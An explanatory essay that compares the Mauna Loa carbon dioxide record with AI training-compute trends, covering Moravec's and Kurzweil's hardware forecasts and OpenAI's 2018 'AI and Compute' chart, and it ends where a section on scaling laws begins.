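# Compute trends and scaling laws as evidence for AI risk, compared with the Keeling curve

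## The carbon dioxide record and what made it evidence

The Keeling curve is the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began it in March 1958. It gave people warning about climate change a measured trend to cite. Around 2018, researchers began to chart the computation used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They also fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict how a system improves as that computation grows, and plotted what the newest systems could do against the date. People who think advanced AI could do grave harm, through misuse or because its makers lose control of it, now cite these trends much as climate scientists cite Keeling's record. How far the comparison holds depends on what made the carbon dioxide readings persuasive.

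### What Keeling measured

Scientists suspected that carbon dioxide was rising long before anyone could show it. Keeling wrote in 1978 that the idea that carbon dioxide from burning fuel might build up and warm the lower air dated from the nineteenth century. When the engineer Guy Callendar argued for it again in 1938, there was still no solid evidence of a rise. The few existing measurements varied widely, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *The Early Keeling Curve*.

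In the 1950s Keeling, then at the California Institute of Technology, built a precise gas manometer, which measures the amount of a gas from its pressure in a known volume. He took air samples day and night on the California coast, in the rain forests of Washington State and in the mountains of Arizona. The air at every site held more carbon dioxide at night, when plants and soils release it into a shallow layer near the ground. Every afternoon, once turbulence had mixed the air, the value settled at about 310 parts per million (ppm). This afternoon value was about the same across much of the Northern Hemisphere, so one well-chosen site could represent a very large volume of air.

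On its first day at Mauna Loa, Keeling's analyser measured 313 ppm of carbon dioxide. The monthly figure rose to a maximum in May, fell until October and then rose again, and the pattern repeated in 1959. *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (Keeling, 1960) attributes the cycle to land plants, which take up the gas in the northern growing season and release it afterwards. Carbon isotopes in air samples were consistent with that explanation. Keeling found no seasonal cycle at the Antarctic stations, which also fits, because the south has much less vegetated land.

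Carbon dioxide was also rising beneath the seasonal cycle. Wherever the data ran past one year, the second year's average was higher than the first, by about 1.3 ppm a year at the South Pole and by between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm over the northern Pacific. Fossil fuel burning would have added about 1.4 ppm a year if nothing removed the gas from the air, so the South Pole figure suggested that the oceans were absorbing none of it. Keeling did not conclude this, because a small change in the seasonal factors could have produced the same match. He was right to be cautious, since two years of data were enough to establish that carbon dioxide was rising but not how fast. Over the 1960s the rise at Mauna Loa averaged only 0.86 ppm a year, according to Betts, Jones and colleagues in *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, and without absorption by plants and oceans the total increase since the industrial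 revolution would have been almost twice as large.

The rate of increase has not been steady since then, either. Keeling et al. (1976) found that the annual average rose 3.4% between 1959 and 1971, with the rise slowing in the mid-1960s and then accelerating, and that similar changes appeared at the South Pole. The average yearly rise was 1.58 ppm in the 1980s, 2.41 in the 2010s and 2.61 in the first half of the 2020s. For 2025, the latest full year, Betts and colleagues give an average of 427.0 ppm, up 2.68 on the year before. Monthly means that year ranged from 424.1 ppm in September to 430.2 in May, so a fair comparison with the first reading has to use the same month. March 2025 averaged 427.7 ppm, about 37% above March 1958. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reported a still higher peak of 432.0 ppm in May 2026.

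### Six questions to put to a record

A rising line is easy to produce, and plenty of rising lines are evidence of nothing much. The carbon dioxide record persuaded people because it had several properties at once, and each of them suggests a question to ask of the AI series:

1. Is there one quantity, in a fixed unit?
2. Does someone measure it directly, or infer it from other things?
3. Does anyone other than the producer measure it?
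4. Has the method stayed constant?
5. Is there a known link from the quantity to harm?
6. Would the trend be the same if nobody published it?

*How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) defines the quantity as a mole fraction, the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of dry air. Air that holds 413 ppm when dry holds only 400.6 ppm once water vapour makes up 3% of it, a difference about as large as five years of the present rise. A count per cubic metre would be a worse measure, because it changes with pressure and temperature even when no gas is added or removed.

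The measurement is direct, but it depends on calibration. Carbon dioxide inside an analyser absorbs light, and the operators have to convert the analyser's response into parts per million (ppm). Keeling did this by comparing the air with mixtures of carbon dioxide in nitrogen, whose content he had determined with a manometer. At Mauna Loa today, staff of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, run five standard gases through the analyser about every two weeks and a reference gas every hour. To catch errors, they also measure two tanks of known content as if they were unknown. The standards are calibrated, through a chain of comparisons, against 15 cylinders whose carbon dioxide content NOAA determines from pressure, volume and temperature, to an estimated accuracy of 0.10 ppm.

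The record's weak point, if it has one, is the choice of which readings to keep. Volcanic vents and the island's farms and engines can disturb the measurements, and the daytime wind brings up air from which plants lower down have already taken carbon dioxide. Keeling saw such disturbances in about half of the early Mauna Loa records. He kept only periods of downslope or strong sideways wind in which the concentration held nearly constant for several hours. NOAA now applies written rules. For instance, it rejects any hour whose five-minute averages scatter by 0.30 ppm or more, and it automatically rejects the hours from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. In 2014, only 37.9% of all hours passed. NOAA keeps the rejected hours in the public file and flags each one, so anyone can redo the selection.

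The best reason to think that such heavy selection doesn't shape the result is that two organisations take the measurements separately. NOAA began its own in 1974 alongside those of Scripps, which has its own calibration scale, analysers and rules for choosing clean air. Neither organisation sells fuel or relies on oil companies for the figures. Between 1974 and 2019 their monthly means differed by 0.07 ppm on average. NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* gives yearly growth ranging from 0.31 ppm in 1964 to 3.36 ppm in 2023, each with an uncertainty of 0.11 ppm based on the scatter between the two programmes.

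The method has stayed consistent, although the equipment and, for a time, the site have changed. NOAA took over maintaining the world's reference scale from Scripps in 1995. In April 2019 it replaced its infrared analyser with a laser instrument that times how quickly light fades between mirrors. In November 2022 lava from Mauna Loa cut the road, and until July 2023 the readings came from Maunakea, a volcano about 21 miles north. The definition of the quantity stayed fixed throughout, and technicians checked each new scale against the old one, so figures from 1958 and 2026 measure the same thing.

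Physics had linked carbon dioxide to harm before Keeling's record began, so there was already a reason to care if the level rose. Carbon dioxide traps heat in the lower atmosphere, which changes weather patterns and contributes to heat waves, droughts and heavier rain. It also makes the oceans more acidic. The World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) reports that the global average in 2025 was 426.8 ppm, or 153% of its level in 1750. Keeling's readings alone could not establish climate sensitivity, which is the amount of warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

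Publishing the carbon dioxide record can affect later readings, because governments can read the curve and cut emissions, but the effect is slow and small. Even when the Covid-19 lockdowns cut emissions across the world in 2020, Betts and colleagues lowered their forecast of that year's rise only from 2.74 to 2.48 ppm, and the actual rise was 2.52. More importantly, no one burns coal to keep the curve on its trend, whereas a technology company can look at a chart of progress in its own industry and set its budget to stay on the trend. The chart is then partly a cause of the progress it records.

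### Terms for the AI series

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output also depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers start with random values for the parameters and run a training procedure that adjusts them using examples, called training data. Language models are trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens.

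Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt tasks and reward it when it succeeds, so that successful behaviour becomes more likely.

Researchers usually measure progress in pretraining by the loss, the average error of the model's predictions, where lower is better. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. If that probability was 1, the error is 0; if it was one half, 0.69; and if it was one tenth, 2.3. The loss is also called log-perplexity. It depends on the text and on how the text is split into tokens, so losses from two laboratories are comparable only if both used the same text and adjusted for any difference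 in tokenization.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. The scores are less firm than they look, partly because they depend on how the model is prompted. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on a set of trivia questions. It got 64.3% right when given only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several. Test questions are also often on the open web, so they may end up in the training data. Brown and colleagues checked for this, and either left out or marked with an asterisk the results they thought it might have raised.

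Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. This total is different from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second.

For most language models there is a simple way to estimate it, which comes from Kaplan and colleagues. To make a prediction from one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The training procedure then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, or 4 operations. The total is 6 operations per parameter for every token of training:

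training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would take about ten years to do this.

The rule omits some computation, such as the work of relating each token to the ones before it, but for GPT-3 this adds only about 1.4% by Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula. The rule also suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, in which the model writes much of its own training text and the developer may use only part of it, so the size of a dataset no longer determines the total compute. Anyone who knows the two inputs can calculate the total, but outsiders have no instrument for measuring a data centre's computation as Keeling had for measuring carbon dioxide in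 the air.

Most AI charts have a logarithmic axis because the values span a wide range. Each equal step up this axis multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. Brown and colleagues trace the growth of language models from 100 million parameters in 2018 to GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020. On an ordinary axis with GPT-3 at a height of 17.5 centimetres, the 2018 model would sit a tenth of a millimetre above the baseline. On a logarithmic axis both are easy to see, and growth at a constant percentage rate becomes a straight line.

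The slope of such a line is usually given as a doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Growth from 100 million to 175 billion parameters is a factor of 1,750, or nearly 11 doublings. Over about two years, that is a doubling time of a little over two months. The figure depends on the endpoints. If the series stops at the 17-billion-parameter model released a few months before GPT-3, the doubling time rises to nearly three months.

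A logarithmic axis also makes errors look small. Doubling a value moves its point by less than a third of the distance between powers of ten, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can still be close to the trend line. The Mauna Loa measurements are generally accurate to better than 0.2 ppm, or about one part in two thousand at present levels.

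## Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware charts, 1988 to 2005

Long before anyone charted training compute, two writers used the falling price of computing to forecast when machines would match people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did so in *Mind Children* (1988). Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition, ended *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) with the prospect of machines more intelligent than humans, and gave dates for it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Their charts, like Keeling's, cover many decades, but they track computers in general rather than AI.

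### How the charts worked

Moravec and Kurzweil divided each computer's speed by its price and plotted the result against the year on a logarithmic axis. They then estimated how much computing a human brain does, marked that level on the same axis, and extended the trend line until it reached that level.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. An instruction is one basic step, such as adding two numbers. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used 49 machines and dollars adjusted for inflation. Both curves bent upwards even on a logarithmic axis, so the growth rate itself was increasing. Moravec estimated that computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and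 every 12 months by the late 1990s. Kurzweil estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950. Some of this regularity was deliberate, since computer makers treated the two-year doubling as a pace they had to match.

Moravec rated animals on the same scale. He estimated that a 100-MIPS computer, such as the one in the self-driving vehicle Navlab, matched the computing power of a housefly, which has 100,000 neurons. He put the human brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, and expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.

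### From the retina to the whole brain

The human figure rests on one small piece of tissue. The retina, at the back of the eye, sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre reports an edge or a movement at one point in the image, about ten times a second. Moravec knew from his own field that a computer vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

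1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 10^14.

The multiplication by 100,000 is much less certain than the retina figure, and Moravec changed it later. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. For *Mind Children* he started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. *Mind Children* had predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would have the necessary power by 2030, and that date barely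 moved because the price of computing had fallen fast enough to offset the tenfold increase.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer when it played, or one-thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

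Kurzweil counted connections rather than working from the retina. He assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), lowers this to 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and gives 10^19 for one that models every neuron and connection in detail. Anders Sandberg, a reviewer in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), also got 10^16, by counting signals between groups of neurons in the cortex. Moravec objected to this way of counting because he wanted to know what an efficient program would need to get the same result, and brain tissue may use a great many signals to do what a program does in a few steps. Nobody could settle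 the matter, so the brain's level on the chart was uncertain by a factor of at least 100.

### What a wrong brain estimate costs in years

Kurzweil's answer was that this hardly matters. If the line keeps rising exponentially, an error in the level only delays the crossing:

delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

A hundredfold error is 6.6 doublings. Kurzweil, who assumed a doubling time of about a year that would go on shrinking, put the cost at roughly six years. The delay is longer if computing gets cheaper more slowly:

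| Doubling time | Hundredfold error | Thousandfold error | Billionfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 18 months | 10 years | 15 years | 45 years |
| 2.1 years | 14 years | 21 years | 63 years |

At a panel published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil replied that even a billionfold error would delay his forecast by only 26 years.

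The forecast is right only if the hardware trend continues for long enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a workshop held the year before, where most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off before it matched the brain.

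Vinge turned the hardware trend into a warning. Relying "largely" on the steady curve of hardware progress, for which he cited Moravec, he forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the human era to end shortly afterwards, and listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. The philosopher Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also compared the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware, and made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

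### How the forecasts have held up

The best early check on the price line is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He estimated the cost of a standard bundle of calculations on each of 253 devices, from hand arithmetic and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. The cost fell at a continuously compounded rate of 37% a year between 1945 and 1980, halving every 1.9 years, and 64% a year after that, halving every 1.1 years. Moravec and Kurzweil were therefore about right on how fast the cost fell in the second half of the twentieth century.

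Nordhaus's data fit their account of smooth acceleration less well. He found almost no trend in cost before the war, an abrupt break in about 1944, and a slow decade in the 1970s. Moravec had estimated a thousandfold gain over hand calculation from 1900 to 1940, whereas Nordhaus estimated that the best pre-war machines were between ten and a hundred times as fast as a person with a pencil. Nordhaus warned that his own figures for that period could contain large errors. The two series are also not fully independent, because he used one of Moravec's formulas to rate some machines. He tested his index by timing a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The result was within about 15% of the index, after a rise of about 400 billion times over hand calculation. However, AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* notes that figures from an earlier version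 of his study differ from other sources by orders of magnitude, for reasons the group had not traced.

The acceleration then stopped. Grace (2017) found that computing prices had recently been falling substantially more slowly than before. She also found the data very noisy. The errors hardly matter on a chart spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but they can hide several years of recent change. The research organisation Epoch AI later surveyed 47 AI chips and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years from 2010 to 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. According to *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, computing would become about ten times cheaper between 2023 and 2030 if the rate of improvement stayed constant, and about a thousand times cheaper if it kept accelerating.

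Moravec's hardware dates have nonetheless been fairly accurate. *Mind Children* forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and by 2004 Virginia Tech had exceeded that with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, performs up to about 83 trillion operations per second at standard precision, or 5 × 10^13 per $1,000. That is half of Moravec's later, higher target, which the card exceeds when it uses the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 operations per second in about 2023. At standard precision the card falls short of that by a factor of nearly 200, which is a delay of 16 years at a 2.1-year doubling time.

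The predicted dates for human-level machines are harder to score because they depended on more than the hardware trend. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware necessary but not sufficient. In a 2001 reply quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked*, he expected the hardware by 2020 and the software around 2030, and the software date can't be derived from a chart of hardware prices. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by his predicted range of 2005 to 2030.

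Those deadlines have not yet passed. In December 2026 they look far better than the few centuries that many long-time AI researchers suggested to Moravec in the 1990s. He also correctly predicted the order in which AI would gain abilities. He compared AI to a flood that would cover theorem proving and chess before it reached physical skills such as hand-eye coordination, and AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, while robots remain clumsy. But his earliest forecast, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), was much too early, since he thought machines might equal humans within about a decade.

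### Why the charts persuaded few people

Moravec's own account of AI's first decades gives the strongest reason to doubt that the charts were good evidence about AI. Between 1960 and 1990, the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold, but the computers AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets fell as fast as prices. Researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*). By 1990, the price line showed thirty years of spectacular growth, while progress in AI had been disappointing. The line tracked how much computing power $1,000 could buy, and for most of its length this had no visible connection with how much AI programs used or what they could do.

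Many researchers also thought computing power was the wrong thing to watch. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, responded to an early version of the argument in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers could reach it with good enough programs. But he allowed that the shortest route might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

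Moravec replied that the thirty-year stall in AI supported his argument, because the computers available to most AI researchers had not improved during that time either. Chess was the exception, since computer makers lent their best machines to chess programs for the publicity. The programs' ratings rose steadily, from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. When other AI researchers' computers began to improve, from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 500 in 1998, programs that read text and recognised speech soon followed.

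The economist Robin Hanson objected that chess, vision, speech and handwriting were fields many AI researchers had avoided precisely because they seemed to need fast computers. Those researchers worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was a lack of knowledge, which someone would have to encode, and faster machines would not obviously help with that. The objection was good on the evidence of 1998, but language models such as GPT-3 have since weakened it a great deal, because they acquire knowledge by training on text, which takes computation. Moravec and Kurzweil were right that computing power was the input that mattered, although Kurzweil wrongly expected the software to come mainly from scanning and copying the brain.

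Moravec and Kurzweil were wrong about who would pay for the hardware. A computer running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would need about a century to train GPT-3. The brain's speed is a guide to the computing power needed to run a mind, but training one takes far more computation, which is why Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast estimated training compute instead. Moravec foresaw part of this when he imagined factory computers, a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would process the training data and copy the results into every robot. But he based his date for human-level machines on when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough, because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what a person could do more cheaply.

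In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec calculated that the hardware for full AI would arrive in year 20 if a thousand researchers each had an ordinary workstation, but in year 14 if the whole budget went to ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each. He set the second option aside because he thought ten people could not make enough discoveries in the time. AI companies later hired many researchers and bought supercomputers too, and the computation used for a single AI system began to grow much faster than the price of computing fell.

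## OpenAI's "AI and Compute" chart of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by the researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems from 2012 to 2017 and plotted it on a logarithmic axis. The compute used in the largest training runs had risen more than 300,000-fold, with a best-fit doubling time of 3.4 months. Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of chips doubles roughly every two years, would have given only a sevenfold rise over the same period.

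### What the chart counted

Moravec and Kurzweil had charted how much computing $1,000 could buy, whether or not anyone used it for AI. Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations that developers had used to train particular models. They thought compute per model was the figure most likely to track how powerful the best models were. The capacity of the biggest data centre would have been a worse guide, because developers can usefully divide a training run among only so many chips.

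The chart starts with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that popularised deep learning (training models whose parameters are arranged in many successive layers). The highest point is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Most of the other systems recognised images or speech, translated text or played games. Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate how much they used.

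They made the estimates in two ways. Where they knew a model's design, they counted the operations. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images, going through the whole set 90 times, and each image took 0.75 billion paired multiplications and additions:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

The 2 counts both operations in each pair, and the 3 adds the cost of working backwards through the model. The second method starts from the hardware. AlexNet trained for between five and six days on two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed:

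2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

The two methods often agreed about this closely. Amodei and Hernandez checked most of their figures with the systems' developers, and aimed to be within a factor of two or three. A few estimates were rougher. The version of Google's translation system in use had trained on more data than the published one, and they estimated that it took between 10 and 100 times as much compute, so they multiplied the figure for the published training run by about 32.

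Errors of this size hardly change the doubling time. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings in 62 months. The doubling time would be 3.7 months if the true rise was 100,000-fold, and 3.1 months if it was 900,000-fold. The choice of systems is a bigger worry, since there were only 15 and they were loosely selected. DQN, a program that played Atari games, is on the chart although it used about one two-hundredth of AlexNet's compute, and a low point near the start makes the fitted line steeper.

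The figures also changed slightly after publication. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), posted the next day, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months for compute and 18 months for Moore's law. AI Impacts had not verified the calculations, so at first nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the chart.

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems to the chart, going back to the perceptron, a simple learning machine of 1959. Before 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. OpenAI concluded that the booms and busts in AI funding had made little difference to the compute that learning systems used. This seems to conflict with Moravec's account, in which AI researchers' computers barely improved between 1960 and 1990. The extended chart can't settle the matter, because it shows no systems between the perceptron and NETtalk,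 a program of the late 1980s that learned to read text aloud. OpenAI intended its estimates for these older systems to be right only to an order of magnitude.

### The argument for preparing

Amodei and Hernandez concluded that, while the trend lasted, it was "worth preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities." They did not claim to know how long it would last, but they saw room for several more years of growth, because the largest training runs used hardware that had cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. They thought even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made work on safety and malicious use urgent, because governments and developers would otherwise react too late.

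This is a sensible argument about risk, but it needs a link between compute and capability. The chart doesn't show this link, because it doesn't measure what any system could do. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many areas, which was a fair reading of the field but not something they had measured. They also listed important results that had used little compute, including the transformer, the model design that OpenAI later used for GPT-3. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute, so anyone looking only at the top of the chart would have missed it.

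At a congressional hearing in June 2018, Representative Lipinski asked OpenAI's Greg Brockman why he seemed to expect faster progress than the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Brockman cited the 300,000-fold rise in reply, as IPWatchdog (2018) reported. He also made a more confident forecast than the one in the blog post, telling the committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology.

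Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, drew the opposite lesson from the same data. AI's improvement was already visible, so if it had taken far more compute than people realised, each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought. The growth in compute was also harder to sustain than they thought, so progress should slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level. Garfinkel pointed out that people in other fields usually treat fast-rising research costs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending grows exponentially while the supply of new drugs stays flat.

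Garfinkel was right that the chart alone gave no reason to expect very capable systems soon, because that expectation also requires an estimate of how much compute such systems need. But his pessimistic reading has proved a poor forecast. Although the growth in compute slowed almost at once, most of the abilities that people now find impressive or alarming came after the slowdown.

### How long the money could last

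Chips were getting cheaper far too slowly to explain a 3.4-month doubling. Most of the growth had to come from developers using more chips and paying for them, and that could not go on for long. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out the limit two months after the chart appeared. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, and asked how long it would take to reach the most that anyone might pay:

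- A large technology company might spend $20 billion, roughly the whole annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that in about 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share it spent on the atomic bomb project at its peak. That would take five to six years.
- If new hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper as well, the trend could last another three to four years.

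Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. Brockman's figure of five years looked bold by this estimate, because private companies would have dropped out by then.

Carey also showed why a trend that had to end soon might still matter. A middling estimate of the computation needed to simulate a human brain was 10^18 operations per second. Simulating 18 years of childhood at that rate would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which the trend would pass within 3.5 years. If a learning program were as efficient as a person, this might be enough to train it to an adult's level. AlphaGo Zero had already used enough by Moravec's much lower brain estimate, but by the highest estimate Carey considered, the money would run out long before the trend reached the required amount. Any date for human-level AI based on the trend therefore still depended on the same uncertain figure for the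 brain.

In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) priced the trend at the rates Google charged for renting its AI chips. The trend implied a model costing over $450 million by the end of 2021. In May 2023 the cost would pass the $13.25 billion spent on the whole search for the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would pass US GDP. Cheaper computing would delay the GDP crossing only slightly, to November 2026 if the price halved every four years and to May 2027 if it halved every two years. Kurzweil had used the same arithmetic to argue that a huge error in his brain estimate would shift his forecast by only a few years.

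There would not have been enough chips either. Lohn and Musser estimated that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had undercounted the chips tenfold, the trend would reach that limit only a year later.

They expected the trend to break within two to three years and thought it might have broken already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date. Yet they also wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. A shortfall of that size is easy to overlook on a logarithmic chart.

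### How the trend broke

The trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to the chart and found that the record for training compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before. By April 2021, a training run would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute to stay on the trend line.

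Money can't have been the binding limit that Carey described, because the largest runs still cost millions of dollars rather than billions. Part of the explanation is that the chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than almost any other system of its time. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* treats it as an outlier, since most of its compute went into generating practice games. OpenAI still described its period fairly well, since *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 systems from the same years. Epoch AI also tentatively suggests that AI experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing power already available. In that case, developers could have grown quickly by using more of the existing chips, until they reached about 10^22 FLOP and had to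 build large dedicated clusters.

Growth since then has been slower but still very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. A 3.4-month doubling is 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5-fold a year. The two rates sound similar, but the difference compounds:

| Years | Doubling every 3.4 months | Fivefold a year | Ratio |
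|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 133 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 18,000 | 625 | 28 |
| 8 | 316 million | 390,625 | 810 |

Someone who extended the 2018 line for eight years would have been wrong by a factor of about 800. That figure depends heavily on the slower growth rate, which Epoch AI estimates at fourfold to sixfold a year. Across that range, the error would be a factor of about 190 to 4,800.

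The 2018 trend line overshoots by more when measured from the chart's highest point, AlphaGo Zero in 2017, because the record for training compute hardly rose between then and GPT-3 in 2020. The largest training run with a public estimate in Epoch AI's summary is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 3,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, whereas extending the 2018 line would have given an increase of about 170 million times.

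Spending grew more slowly than the chart's trend line required. Carey's figures imply that the cost of the largest experiments would rise between five- and eightfold a year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016. Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the 2018 rate could not last. They were less accurate in expecting developers to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scale. Developers improved their algorithms but also kept multiplying their compute every year.

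Compute kept growing after 2018, but more slowly than the chart's trend. Within three years, the trend line was useless for forecasting the size or cost of a model in a given year. It has been much more useful as a reason to prepare. The trend implied that a model would reach Carey's childhood milestone of 6 × 10^26 FLOP by early 2022, and Grok 4 came close to it in 2025, about three and a half years late.

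## The scaling-law papers of 2020 and 2022

Scaling laws provide part of the measured link between compute and performance that the 2018 chart lacked. They are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the training compute. Researchers fit them to small, cheap training runs and use them to predict the loss of a much larger one.

### The forerunner at Baidu

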